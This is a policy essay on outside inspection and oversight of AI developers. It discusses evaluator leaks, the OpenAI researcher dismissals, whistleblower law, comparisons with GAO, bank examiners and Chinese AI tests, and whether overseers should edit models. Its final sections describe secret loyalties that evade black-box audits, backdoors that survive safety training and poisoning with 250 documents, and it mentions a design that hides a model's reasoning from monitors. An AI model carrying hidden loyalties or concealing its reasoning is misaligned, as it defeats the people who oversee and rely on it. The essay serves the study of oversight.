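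Neither the LLaMA case nor the Mythos case involved an outside evaluator. Developers can cite both as evidence that approved access can go wrong, but there is little public evidence that evaluators pass secrets to rivals. Anthropic nonetheless excludes model architecture even from METR's employee-like access because it considers the risk of a leak high, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

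A leaked training method gives a rival no control over the original developer's model. But if the inspector threatened to reveal Larkspur's method unless the company retrained the assistant, that threat would count as command under the working test. The threatened loss of business would come from rivals copying Larkspur's work, not from customers learning about its headphones.

### Information that inspectors pass on

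The United Nations created the Special Commission, or UNSCOM, in 1991 to oversee the removal of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it staff and intelligence equipment. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made this much harder to dismiss, although Iraq had also obstructed inspections for its own reasons. Later that year, the UN replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

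If staff at a government institute that tests AI models learn that a model can break into a certain kind of system, their country's intelligence agencies may want the method. A developer that agreed only to a safety inspection could then end up supplying a cyberweapon. A rule that the institute use its findings only for safety would help, but a foreign developer would have little way to check that the institute followed it.

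Information can also leak from the inspector to the company under inspection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of American audit firms. Between 2015 and 2017, one of these firms, KPMG, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from people who worked for the board or had left it for KPMG. Some of KPMG's staff reviewed and altered their work on those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission $50 million to settle charges over this and over staff cheating on training exams.

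The stolen lists let KPMG influence the inspectors' findings without swaying any inspector's judgement. An AI developer that knew which checkpoints an evaluator would choose could similarly fix problems in those checkpoints and leave the rest alone. A confidentiality agreement that binds only the evaluator would not prevent this.

### Findings outside the agreed channel

A finding can put pressure on a developer even when it reaches people with no formal authority over the inspection. On 29 October 2026, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about security at OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied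 that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

The lawmakers attributed this account to The New York Times. They noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar. They asked OpenAI to continue its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Their letter couldn't compel OpenAI to do so. They could ask about the warnings only because the information had become public.

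An inspector could also use a finding without publishing it. Suppose the Larkspur inspector threatens to tell a newspaper about the 1,400 answers unless the company retrains its assistant within a week. Under the working test this counts as steering, because the only consequence of refusing is that people learn the facts. But if Larkspur agrees, the public never finds out, and the inspector has gained influence over the model by staying silent. The test is too lenient about such bargains. An inspector who publishes the finding regardless of what the company decides has less influence over the repair, but serves the people who rely on the report.

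### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. A design that hides the steps would be a trade secret and a safety concern, so a leak about it could help rivals and also warn the public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused".

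OpenAI began looking for the source. According to the Journal's report, OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom the investigators suspected of being the leaker. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

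OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement of 9 October that the investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it generally kept employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

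All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing.

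In a post quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on a proposal for developers to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

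Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

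The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages could conceal a leak, but Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing secrets or private details. It could still have told the researchers in writing what they had mishandled, which they say it never did.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to outsiders, even if OpenAI had good grounds. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe. Their letter asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls clear and good rules on this "a key early test".

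A small change in each person's willingness to speak can greatly affect whether an evaluator hears about a problem. Suppose 20 engineers know that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it. The chance that the evaluator hears about it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If fear lowers each engineer's chance to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to about 33%. Real engineers' decisions would not be independent, since one dismissal could frighten them all.

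OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo sets rules for conversations with staff. OpenAI must be involved when the employee isn't on its approved list, so an engineer who fears the company's reaction has little reason to approach Apollo.

### What an output limit can stop

A developer can prevent the theft of weights by limiting how much data leaves the room where inspectors work. Hurel and colleagues list "no-export environments" among their safeguards, and a less strict version would allow a small amount out each day. If a model's weights fill 1 terabyte and 1 megabyte can leave the room each day, copying the weights would take a million days, or about 2,700 years. A thief who rounded each weight from 16 bits to 4 would still need nearly 700 years.

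The limit has to stay low because at 1 gigabyte a day, someone could copy the full file in less than three years. But an inspector may need to handle far more than a megabyte of data. If a model has 100 layers with 10,000 activations each, and each activation takes two bytes, the activations for a single token take up 2 megabytes. The inspector would therefore have to train probes and run comparisons inside the room, then take out only the results. Secure enclaves can enforce a similar arrangement in software.

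An output limit does much less to protect trade secrets than to protect model weights. A page describing a training method might take up only 3,000 bytes. A megabyte of the model's answers contains roughly 250,000 tokens, so a limit of one megabyte a day would still give a rival about 90 million tokens a year for distillation. The developer could restrict the number of answers that leave and check the files, but neither measure would stop an inspector from remembering the training method.

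A damaging finding is smaller still. The sentence "Larkspur's assistant chose Larkspur headphones in 1,400 of 2,000 answers." takes up 73 bytes and would fit within the daily one-megabyte limit more than 13,000 times. Larkspur could stop it only by reading everything the inspector sent out and deciding what to allow, which would turn a safeguard against theft into a right to approve the report. An automatic limit on volume, with checks only for weights and specified secrets, avoids giving Larkspur that right.

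### Dates, legal protection and job bans

If the inspector must publish on a fixed date, they can't offer to keep the finding quiet in return for a change to the model. Larkspur might still retrain the assistant before publication, but it would know that the original result would come out anyway. An employee or evaluator also has less reason to leak a finding that the public will soon see.

Some findings need an exception because publishing them immediately would help attackers. One example is a working method for taking over users' agents that the developer has not yet repaired the flaw behind. Hurel and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure, in which the evaluator and developer agree when and how to release the finding. On the fixed date, the evaluator could report that a flaw exists and how serious it is, but withhold the instructions until a later deadline. Without a final deadline,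 a developer could keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair.

Fixed dates do little for an employee whose employer never lets the evaluator see the problem. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to an independent evaluator such as METR. Since 2016, federal law has also protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover disclosures about a dangerous model when no one is suspected of breaking the law.

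The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A promise would be easier to get than a new law, but OpenAI would decide whether someone was a whistleblower or had mishandled information, which is what the two sides dispute in the October cases. A law could protect confidential disclosures to approved evaluators and leave that decision to a court. It should not protect someone who hands over weights, because an evaluator can investigate a switched-off monitor without a copy of the model. Evaluators are also better able than newspapers to check an employee's claim against the company's records before publishing it.

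Non-compete clauses address the risk that inspectors will use one developer's secrets while working for a rival. Hurel and colleagues include these clauses among the protections against rebuilding a model. A clause could bind only the individuals who had seen Anthropic's training methods, barring them from working with OpenAI for a year while others in their organisation did so. This may be difficult for a small evaluator with only a few qualified people.

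The KPMG case is a reason to restrict moves to the inspected company too. An evaluator who joins the developer brings knowledge of the next test, and one who hopes for a job there may be reluctant to criticise it. A waiting period would reduce both problems, but if it were too long, skilled researchers might go straight to the developers instead of becoming evaluators.

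## Inspectors with and without power to punish: state auditors, bank examiners and governments

AI developers have dealt with outside inspectors for only a few years, so there is little evidence about which kinds of inspector they heed. Governments have been inspecting public agencies and banks for much longer. Some of these inspectors can only read and report, while others can fine or even close an institution that ignores them. Those who can only report should get few results if institutions respond mainly to the power to punish, and more if inspection itself changes behaviour.

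### An auditor that cannot give orders

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal agencies for Congress. It can read their records and question their staff, and it publishes most of what it finds. It recommends changes but can't order an agency to make them.

Agencies nevertheless follow most of GAO's advice. By the end of September 2026, they had implemented 78% of the recommendations GAO made in fiscal year 2021, just short of the 80% target for fiscal year 2026, according to GAO's *Performance*, a page of annual results.

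GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* explains how staff arrive at the rate. They check what an agency says it has done by interviewing officials, reading documents or looking at the agency's databases, and a senior executive reviews each recommendation they mark as implemented. GAO considers the rate conservative because it excludes partial implementation, though including it would probably raise the rate only modestly. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* separately tallies its work on duplicated programmes and reports that agencies and Congress had fully addressed 72% of 2,148 items and partly addressed another 5%.

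GAO measured the rate after four years until fiscal year 2025, when it switched to five. It says it added a year because problems had become more complex and often involved several agencies. The change makes the trend look better than it is. The 70% rate for 2024 and the 77% rate for 2025 cover the same recommendations from 2020, and the second is higher because agencies had an extra year. Agencies used to reach 75% to 77% in four years, so 78% after five suggests that they have become slower.

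There are better reasons to think the rate overstates GAO's influence. GAO tries to make recommendations that are feasible and cost-effective, and it addresses them to people with the authority to act. An auditor that proposed only easy changes could score close to 100%. Agencies might also have made some of the changes anyway. If an agency adopts 78 of 100 recommendations but would have adopted 50 of them without an audit, GAO has changed only 28 decisions. GAO's staff have to document that their work caused any financial saving they claim, but GAO sets out no such requirement for the implementation rate.

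The rate also counts trivial and important recommendations equally. GAO marks some open recommendations as priorities for an agency's head, and agencies implement these much less often. NASA's overall rate is 72%, but ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026) reports that the agency dealt with none of its priority items in the year after GAO's last letter. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence implemented one of 14, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026). Its list shrank mainly because GAO removed the priority label from eight others. The Department of Homeland Security did somewhat better, implementing five of 39 in a little over a year, according to HSToday's *GAO: DHS Faces 39 Priority Recommendations*.

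These figures are not directly comparable with the 78%. Agencies had about one year to act instead of five, and the priority list includes only recommendations that agencies have not already implemented, so difficult cases accumulate on it. Still, GAO's advice seems to have the least effect on the items that an agency's head most needs to act on.

GAO also has power behind it, in effect, because it belongs to the legislative branch. In fiscal year 2025, it spent 96% of its resources for audit work on subjects that Congress had requested or required. Congress controls agencies' budgets and can turn a recommendation into law, so an official who ignores a GAO report may be questioned about it by the committee that sets the agency's budget. GAO (2026) attributes $10.1 billion of its $62.5 billion in financial benefits for the year to Congress's decision to cut the Department of Energy's lending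 authority. The annual defence act contained more than 60 directives consistent with GAO's work.

### When agencies refuse to open their records

The implementation rate does not account for recommendations that GAO could not make because it never saw the evidence. That gap became much more obvious in 2026, when GAO tried to audit the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut costs and modernise government software.

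GAO spent 18 months asking six agencies what DOGE's staff could reach in their computer systems. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer requests about access. The other four disclosed that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but did not give GAO enough information to determine how much the teams could do in them. One agency's lawyer argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit for a committee's senior minority member. GAO replied that it had a statutory right to the information.

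The consumer finance bureau called GAO's review a "fishing expedition", according to MeriTalk's *GAO: Agencies Failed to Provide Full Records on DOGE System Access*. The bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission said they had found no security incidents involving DOGE, but GAO could not check this because neither agency let it see the systems that record incidents. GAO also lacked records in a separate review in August, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance*. Ten of the 25 agencies it approached did not supply what it had asked for, or supplied it too late, and the Executive Office of the President did not hand over training and financial disclosure records.

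DOGE itself got access more easily. The president's order told agency heads to give it full and prompt access to all unclassified records and systems, as GAO's *DOGE* (2026) notes, and the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies. GAO can sue for records, but a judge dismissed its 2002 suit against Vice President Cheney over his energy task force. A statutory right to read may therefore be less effective than an informal request from someone the agency fears. An AI inspector with a contractual right to see checkpoints but no quick way to enforce it could face the same problem.

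### Examiners who work inside banks

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have both extensive access and strong powers. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation divide the work, and teams of examiners work with the largest banks all year. Examiners can read loan files, internal models and board minutes, and they routinely talk to staff.

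When examiners find a weakness, they can send the bank a confidential finding called a matter requiring attention, which normally requires the bank to submit a plan for correcting the problem. For example, if a bank has lent heavily to owners of office buildings and examiners think its loss estimates are too optimistic, the finding might require the bank to redo the estimates by the end of June. The finding is not formally a legal order, but if the bank does nothing, its supervisors can lower its confidential rating, which may prevent it from buying another bank. In serious cases they can issue a public cease-and-desist order, impose fines or remove executives. By the test applied to Larkspur, examiners therefore have some command over banks, even though they never approve individual loans.

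Economists have trouble measuring what bank supervision achieves, because supervisors pay most attention to banks that are already in trouble. A simple comparison could show that closely watched banks fail more often, even if supervision helps them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) addresses this problem by using a bank's size rank within its Federal Reserve district. Records of examiners' hours show that the largest banks in each of the 12 districts get extra attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. A bank with $30 billion in assets might be the largest in one district but well down the list in New York, where it would compete for examiners' time with some of the world's biggest banks.

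Hirtle and her co-authors matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the industry did badly, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is fairly good evidence that closer supervision makes banks safer, though the top bank in a region may differ from its match in some way the researchers did not measure, such as its importance to local politicians.

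The benefits of bank supervision appear mainly in bad times. In *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?*, Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend judging supervision over a whole economic cycle. Someone who measured it over three good years could conclude that it did nothing.

Other researchers have looked for events that changed the amount of supervision for reasons unrelated to a bank's condition. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, lists several such studies, including one by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche on savings institutions in the 1980s. In 1983 a regional supervisor moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. The law and the supervisor's formal powers stayed the same, but examinations fell sharply. The institutions it supervised then took more risks than similar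 ones elsewhere, and their later failures were more expensive.

Bisetti (2023) studies a milder form of inspection, in which the Federal Reserve collects, checks and remotely analyzes banks' financial statements. Bisetti tests whether this helps shareholders by sparing them some of the work of monitoring managers themselves. When a change in an asset-size cutoff reduced the Fed's monitoring of some smaller banking companies, their value to shareholders fell. Supervisors had apparently been restraining managers just by reading accounts from a distance.

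These studies are evidence that inspection matters, because the amount of inspection changed while the supervisors' powers stayed the same. They do not show that inspection would work without those powers. Managers in Texas may have feared an examiner's visit because the examiner could shut them down, and nobody has compared the effects of examiners who can punish banks and examiners who can only write reports.

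Delis and colleagues, cited by Liberty Street Economics, studied punishment more directly and found that banks reduced their risk after public enforcement orders. But supervisors issue these orders when banks are doing badly, and some of those banks would probably have become more cautious without one.

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had strong powers and had identified several of the problems that contributed to the failure. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had been slow to escalate the problems, and the bank had been slow to respond. The power to punish does not help much if a bank expects that supervisors won't use it soon.

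### Policy made in private

Banks have long complained that examiners use findings to make rules without following rulemaking procedures. A regulator that wants to change a regulation normally has to publish a draft and answer comments, and banks can challenge the result in court. An examiner can put the same requirement in a confidential finding. If examiners impose it at 20 banks, it becomes a policy the public has never read. Few banks appeal, because they will face the same examiners next year.

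Lending to heavily indebted companies is a partly public example. In 2013 the three agencies issued guidance warning that debt above six times a company's annual earnings would raise concerns in most industries. The guidance was not formally binding, but many bankers treated it as close to a limit because examiners applied it. In 2017 GAO concluded that it was legally a rule, so the agencies should have submitted it to Congress. The Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew the guidance in December 2025.

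The usual defence of confidential supervision is that publicity could cause the harm that examiners want to prevent. If depositors learned that examiners doubted a bank's loss estimates, they might withdraw their money and bring down a bank that could have corrected the problem. Secrecy may also make banks more willing to admit weaknesses, and lets examiners raise a concern before they can prove it. In their survey of research on supervision, Hirtle and Kovner say that disclosure informs investors but that its effects are hard to separate from those of other supervisory and regulatory changes.

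Fear of a bank run is a good reason to conceal which bank received a finding, but a much weaker reason to conceal what examiners demand of banks in general. Supervisors could publish findings without names, or at least describe the standards behind them, so that anyone could see whether examiners were inventing policy. Publishing a finding about an AI model rarely creates the same danger. If customers leave Larkspur because of its headphone preference, the assistant still works for everyone else. Secrecy about a model makes more sense for security flaws that attackers could still use.

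US regulators have responded mainly by narrowing what examiners may cite. In March 2025 the Comptroller's office told its examiners to stop considering "reputation risk", the danger that a bank's customers or activities will make it unpopular. Critics said examiners had used reputation risk to push banks away from lawful but controversial businesses. The other two agencies followed within months.

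In October 2025 the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a broader rule, under which examiners could issue a matter requiring attention only if a practice had broken a banking law, had materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them if it continued. Examiners could still offer suggestions about other weaknesses but could not require a plan in response. That autumn the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut its supervisory staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

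Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and its former head of supervision, warned that weaker supervision would leave examiners unable to act until it was too late. Supporters of lighter supervision reply that examiners had already issued plenty of findings to Silicon Valley Bank, and that fewer, more serious ones might have received more attention. Both arguments are plausible.

The changes could eventually help show whether the power to make demands matters separately from the power to read. Examiners will mostly keep their access but lose some of their ability to demand a response. If banks stop correcting problems that fall outside the new limits, that would suggest that reading was not enough. But the staff cuts happening at the same time will make any change in bank risk hard to interpret.

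### China's tests of political answers

Bank examiners mostly care about losses. Other inspectors care about what a model says, and their demands can affect everyone who uses it.

China requires developers to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before releasing them. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require such services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. Developers must assess their own services and submit the results, and officials run further tests. Officials can also ask where the training data came from and how staff labelled it. A developer that breaks the rules can receive a warning or have its service suspended.

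A 2024 technical standard sets numerical requirements for this. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and privacy violations. When 1,000 or more of these are sampled, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a third set, which it ought to answer. The third set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass just by making the model refuse all political questions.

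Suppose a service refuses 290 of 300 forbidden questions, or 97%, and also refuses 30 of 300 permitted ones, or 10%. It passes the first requirement but fails the second. The developer then has to make the model answer more of the permitted questions without answering more of the forbidden ones. The government thus determines quite precisely how the model should behave without any official changing its weights.

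By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services. The Financial Times reported that year that officials were questioning models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its model had failed on the first attempt for reasons that were not very clear. The company consulted its peers, guessed what was wrong, adjusted the model and passed months later. This is a clear case of a developer changing a model to suit an inspector. The officials needed to read only the model's answers to their questions, because a developer that failed could not launch.

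It is harder to say how much of Chinese models' caution is due to registration. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, reporters found that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. DeepSeek might have built a similar chatbot without any test, because Chinese internet companies had censored that subject for decades and much of the available training text had already passed through censorship.

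### American questions about chatbots' politics

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last when asked to compare five recent presidents on antisemitism. He asked for internal records about how the companies shaped or suppressed answers, and suggested that they might be deceiving consumers and could lose a federal protection from lawsuits. Reporters pointed out that Microsoft's Copilot had declined to rank anyone in the test he relied on.

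Bailey asked for information and did not order a company to change its model, but a company that receives such a letter can easily guess which chatbot answer would end the inquiry. Instead of searching thousands of documents and paying lawyers to review them, it could have its chatbot decline to rank presidents. There is no public evidence that any of the four companies changed a model because of the letters, but such a change would be hard to detect from outside.

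A right to inspect a model for political bias gives an official much more room to steer it than a right to inspect it for security flaws. The Larkspur inspector had a neutral baseline, an even split between the two brands, but there is none for ranking presidents. An official who calls one ranking biased is usually comparing it with their own.

The federal government has also used its purchasing power. An executive order of July 2025 directed agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Vendors can show this by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and the order directs agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable. A vendor that fails to comply may lose its contract. Like the certificate Larkspur needed to sell to public agencies, this requirement gives the government some control over what companies sell to it. If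 a developer finds it cheaper to maintain one model for everybody, the requirement will also affect private users.

### Persuasion and coercion in US law

American officials may criticise speech and try to persuade people to stop publishing it, but the First Amendment forbids them to threaten people into stopping. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a case about a body with hardly any formal power.

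Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from indecent books but gave it no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone. The commission read books and sent distributors lists of the ones it found objectionable, thanking them in advance for their cooperation. It also told them that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police had received the lists. A police officer then usually visited to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor received at least 35 notices and stopped selling the listed books. The US Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though distributors were formally free to ignore the commission.

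In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the official had real authority, since Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. According to the association, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also sent letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputation risk of doing business with such groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Under the ruling, judges should ask whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They can consider the official's wording and authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. An appeals court later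 dismissed the claim against Vullo personally because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

This legal test is close to the working test for command, but it is narrower because it protects only speech. A regulator that threatens to fine a developer for an unrepaired security flaw is enforcing the law in the ordinary way. The First Amendment also does not restrict private inspectors such as METR. Courts have not settled how far it protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech.

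A demand for records can itself be unconstitutional. In May 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general from pursuing his demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised the social network X. The court thought he had probably made the demand in retaliation for the group's reporting. A developer could make a similar argument against an official who investigated it because of its chatbot's political answers. But it would have to sue, and changing the answers might be cheaper.

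Proving that pressure worked is difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), states and social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs had not shown a sufficient link between the pressure and the removals, partly because the platforms had begun moderating similar content on their own. It therefore did not decide whether the officials had gone too far. GAO's implementation rate has the same problem, since agencies might have made some of the recommended changes anyway.

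### Comparing the inspectors

| Inspector | What it can read | Who learns the findings | What refusal can cost | What it wants | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Agencies' records, by statute, though agencies may refuse | Mostly public | Nothing from GAO itself; Congress may act | Less waste, better management | 78% of recommendations implemented after five years |
| US bank examiners | Almost all of a bank's records, often from inside | The bank, unless there is a public order | Lower ratings, blocked mergers, fines, removal of executives | Safer lending and better controls | Less risk at more closely supervised banks |
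| China's AI regulators | Answers to test questions; details of training data | The developer; the public sees which services are registered | No launch, or suspension | Approved political answers, among other things | At least one developer adjusted a model to pass |
| Missouri's attorney general | Records he requests | The letters were public | A possible investigation or lawsuit | An explanation of chatbots' answers about Trump | None publicly known |
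| US agencies buying AI | Prompts, specifications and test results | The agency | Loss of the contract | Political neutrality, as the government defines it | Not measured |
| Rhode Island's book commission | Books on public sale | Distributors and police | A recommendation to prosecute | Fewer books it considered unsuitable for the young | A distributor withdrew listed books |

Deep access and strong influence don't go together in the table. Rhode Island's commission read only what was already in the shops and still got books withdrawn. China's regulators can control a model's political answers mostly by asking questions. GAO has a legal right to extensive records, yet in 2026 several agencies refused to provide them. Influence seems to depend more on what the person under inspection expects to happen after saying no. The consequence need not come from the inspector, since both GAO and the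 Rhode Island commission relied on others to act.

But the bank studies suggest that inspection itself affects behavior, since risk rose when examiners stopped visiting even though the legal penalties stayed the same. Perhaps a penalty deters people only if they expect someone to notice what they did. If so, steering comes from inspection and the power to punish together, and can't be credited to either alone.

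The comparison can't establish how much each contributes, because the bodies differ in much more than their powers. GAO examines agencies within its own government that depend on Congress for money. Banks accept supervision partly in return for federal deposit insurance, and AI developers receive nothing similar. Chinese companies answer to a ruling party that can punish them in ways not listed in the AI rules. The measures of change also differ, and 78% of recommendations can't be converted into a percentage reduction in risky loans. Cases of successful pressure are also more likely to become known if somebody sues or talks to a newspaper. A bank that quietly followed a confidential finding, or a developer that quietly changed an answer about a president, would not appear in the table.

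A fair experiment would give similar developers the same inspector, with the same access, and vary only the penalty for ignoring a finding. With 200 developers, researchers could assign 100 to each group and compare how many defects each group fixed. This would be hard to run on frontier developers because there are only a few, they watch each other closely, and several answer to more than one government.

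## Whether overseers should be able to change a model

Larkspur's inspector, if permitted to edit the live service, could delete the line in the system prompt that promotes the company's headphones, even if Larkspur objected. Whether an outsider should have that permission depends on what it would achieve that a fine, a court or an order to stop could not.

### The case for write access

A fine or a ban on sales can make it expensive for Larkspur to ignore a finding, and its own engineers can then make the repair. The case for write access usually starts from the concern that a developer may ignore a finding, but write access would add something only if Larkspur preferred to keep paying the fine or defied the ban.

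Delay can also do harm. Suppose a flaw lets thieves empty 500 shoppers' accounts an hour. If Larkspur needs 24 hours to fix it and an inspector with write access needs two, the inspector could save 11,000 accounts. But nobody can test an edit thoroughly in two hours, and switching off the affected feature would be faster still. Urgency is a good reason to let someone stop a model, which doesn't involve deciding what the model should do instead. It is a weaker reason to let them rewrite it, except perhaps when people depend on the service so heavily that stopping it would also be dangerous.

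More troublingly, the developer's own leaders could train a model to have a secret loyalty, meaning that it covertly serves them while appearing to work normally. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. If an inspector reports a secret loyalty to the chief executive, the chief executive may be the person who ordered it.

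Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar addressed this danger in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They want developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to oversee developers more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. None of these measures requires an outsider to edit a model. Neither do Banerjee and Aarne's four policy recommendations, which are government-led attack exercises, voluntary security standards, a centre for sharing threat information, and research programmes.

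Write access wouldn't help much against a secret loyalty that nobody had found. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built with loyalties that operate only in some circumstances, which evaded auditors who could only query the models. It also cites evidence that backdoors can survive safety training, so an outsider who discovered a loyalty might fail to train it away. An executive who still controlled the servers could also restore the old weights. Davidson and his co-authors worry about heads of government as well as heads of companies, and giving a government write access would help such a leader.

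The last premise is that an outsider may need to make or confirm a claimed repair. Confirmation is needed because developers may say they have removed something from a model by "unlearning", which tries to remove the effects of particular information from the weights. Cyphert, Lemley and colleagues (2024) argue that the technique doesn't match what policymakers expect. Larkspur might remove the influence of its marketing department's reviews, but its assistant might still have learned the same preference from other text.

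An inspector can confirm a repair without write access, and can develop one by changing a copy of the model. Larkspur can then adopt or reject the repair. An outsider needs write access to the served model only if Larkspur refuses to make a repair, and in that case the problem is again a lack of enforcement.

### The case against write access

Anyone who can change a widely used model has power over the people who use it. If an assistant advises 10 million shoppers and an edit moves 2% of them from one brand to another, the edit changes what 200,000 people buy. An official who edited the model's answers about elections could influence voters without passing a law or persuading the developer. Someone who sincerely feared a coup by an AI company's chief executive might decide it was safest to put their own allies in charge of the model.

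Governments also disagree about what models should do. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed a policy on AI companies that distort their models' answers. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that the FTC thinks distorting answers to achieve undisclosed objectives may deceive consumers. That could well cover Larkspur's hidden promotion of its headphones. But the FTC also warned companies that change outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. If Colorado and the FTC could both edit the model, each could undo the other's changes, whereas if they can only make legal demands, the developer can ask a court which one to follow.

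The security objection is that every new set of credentials gives attackers another way in, and Hurel and colleagues rate write access as the riskiest kind. Suppose 20 of Larkspur's employees can each change the model alone, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of losing their login to an attacker. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Adding ten outside overseers with the same access and risk raises it to about 26%. An attacker who got in might not need to change much. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic study in which 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights.

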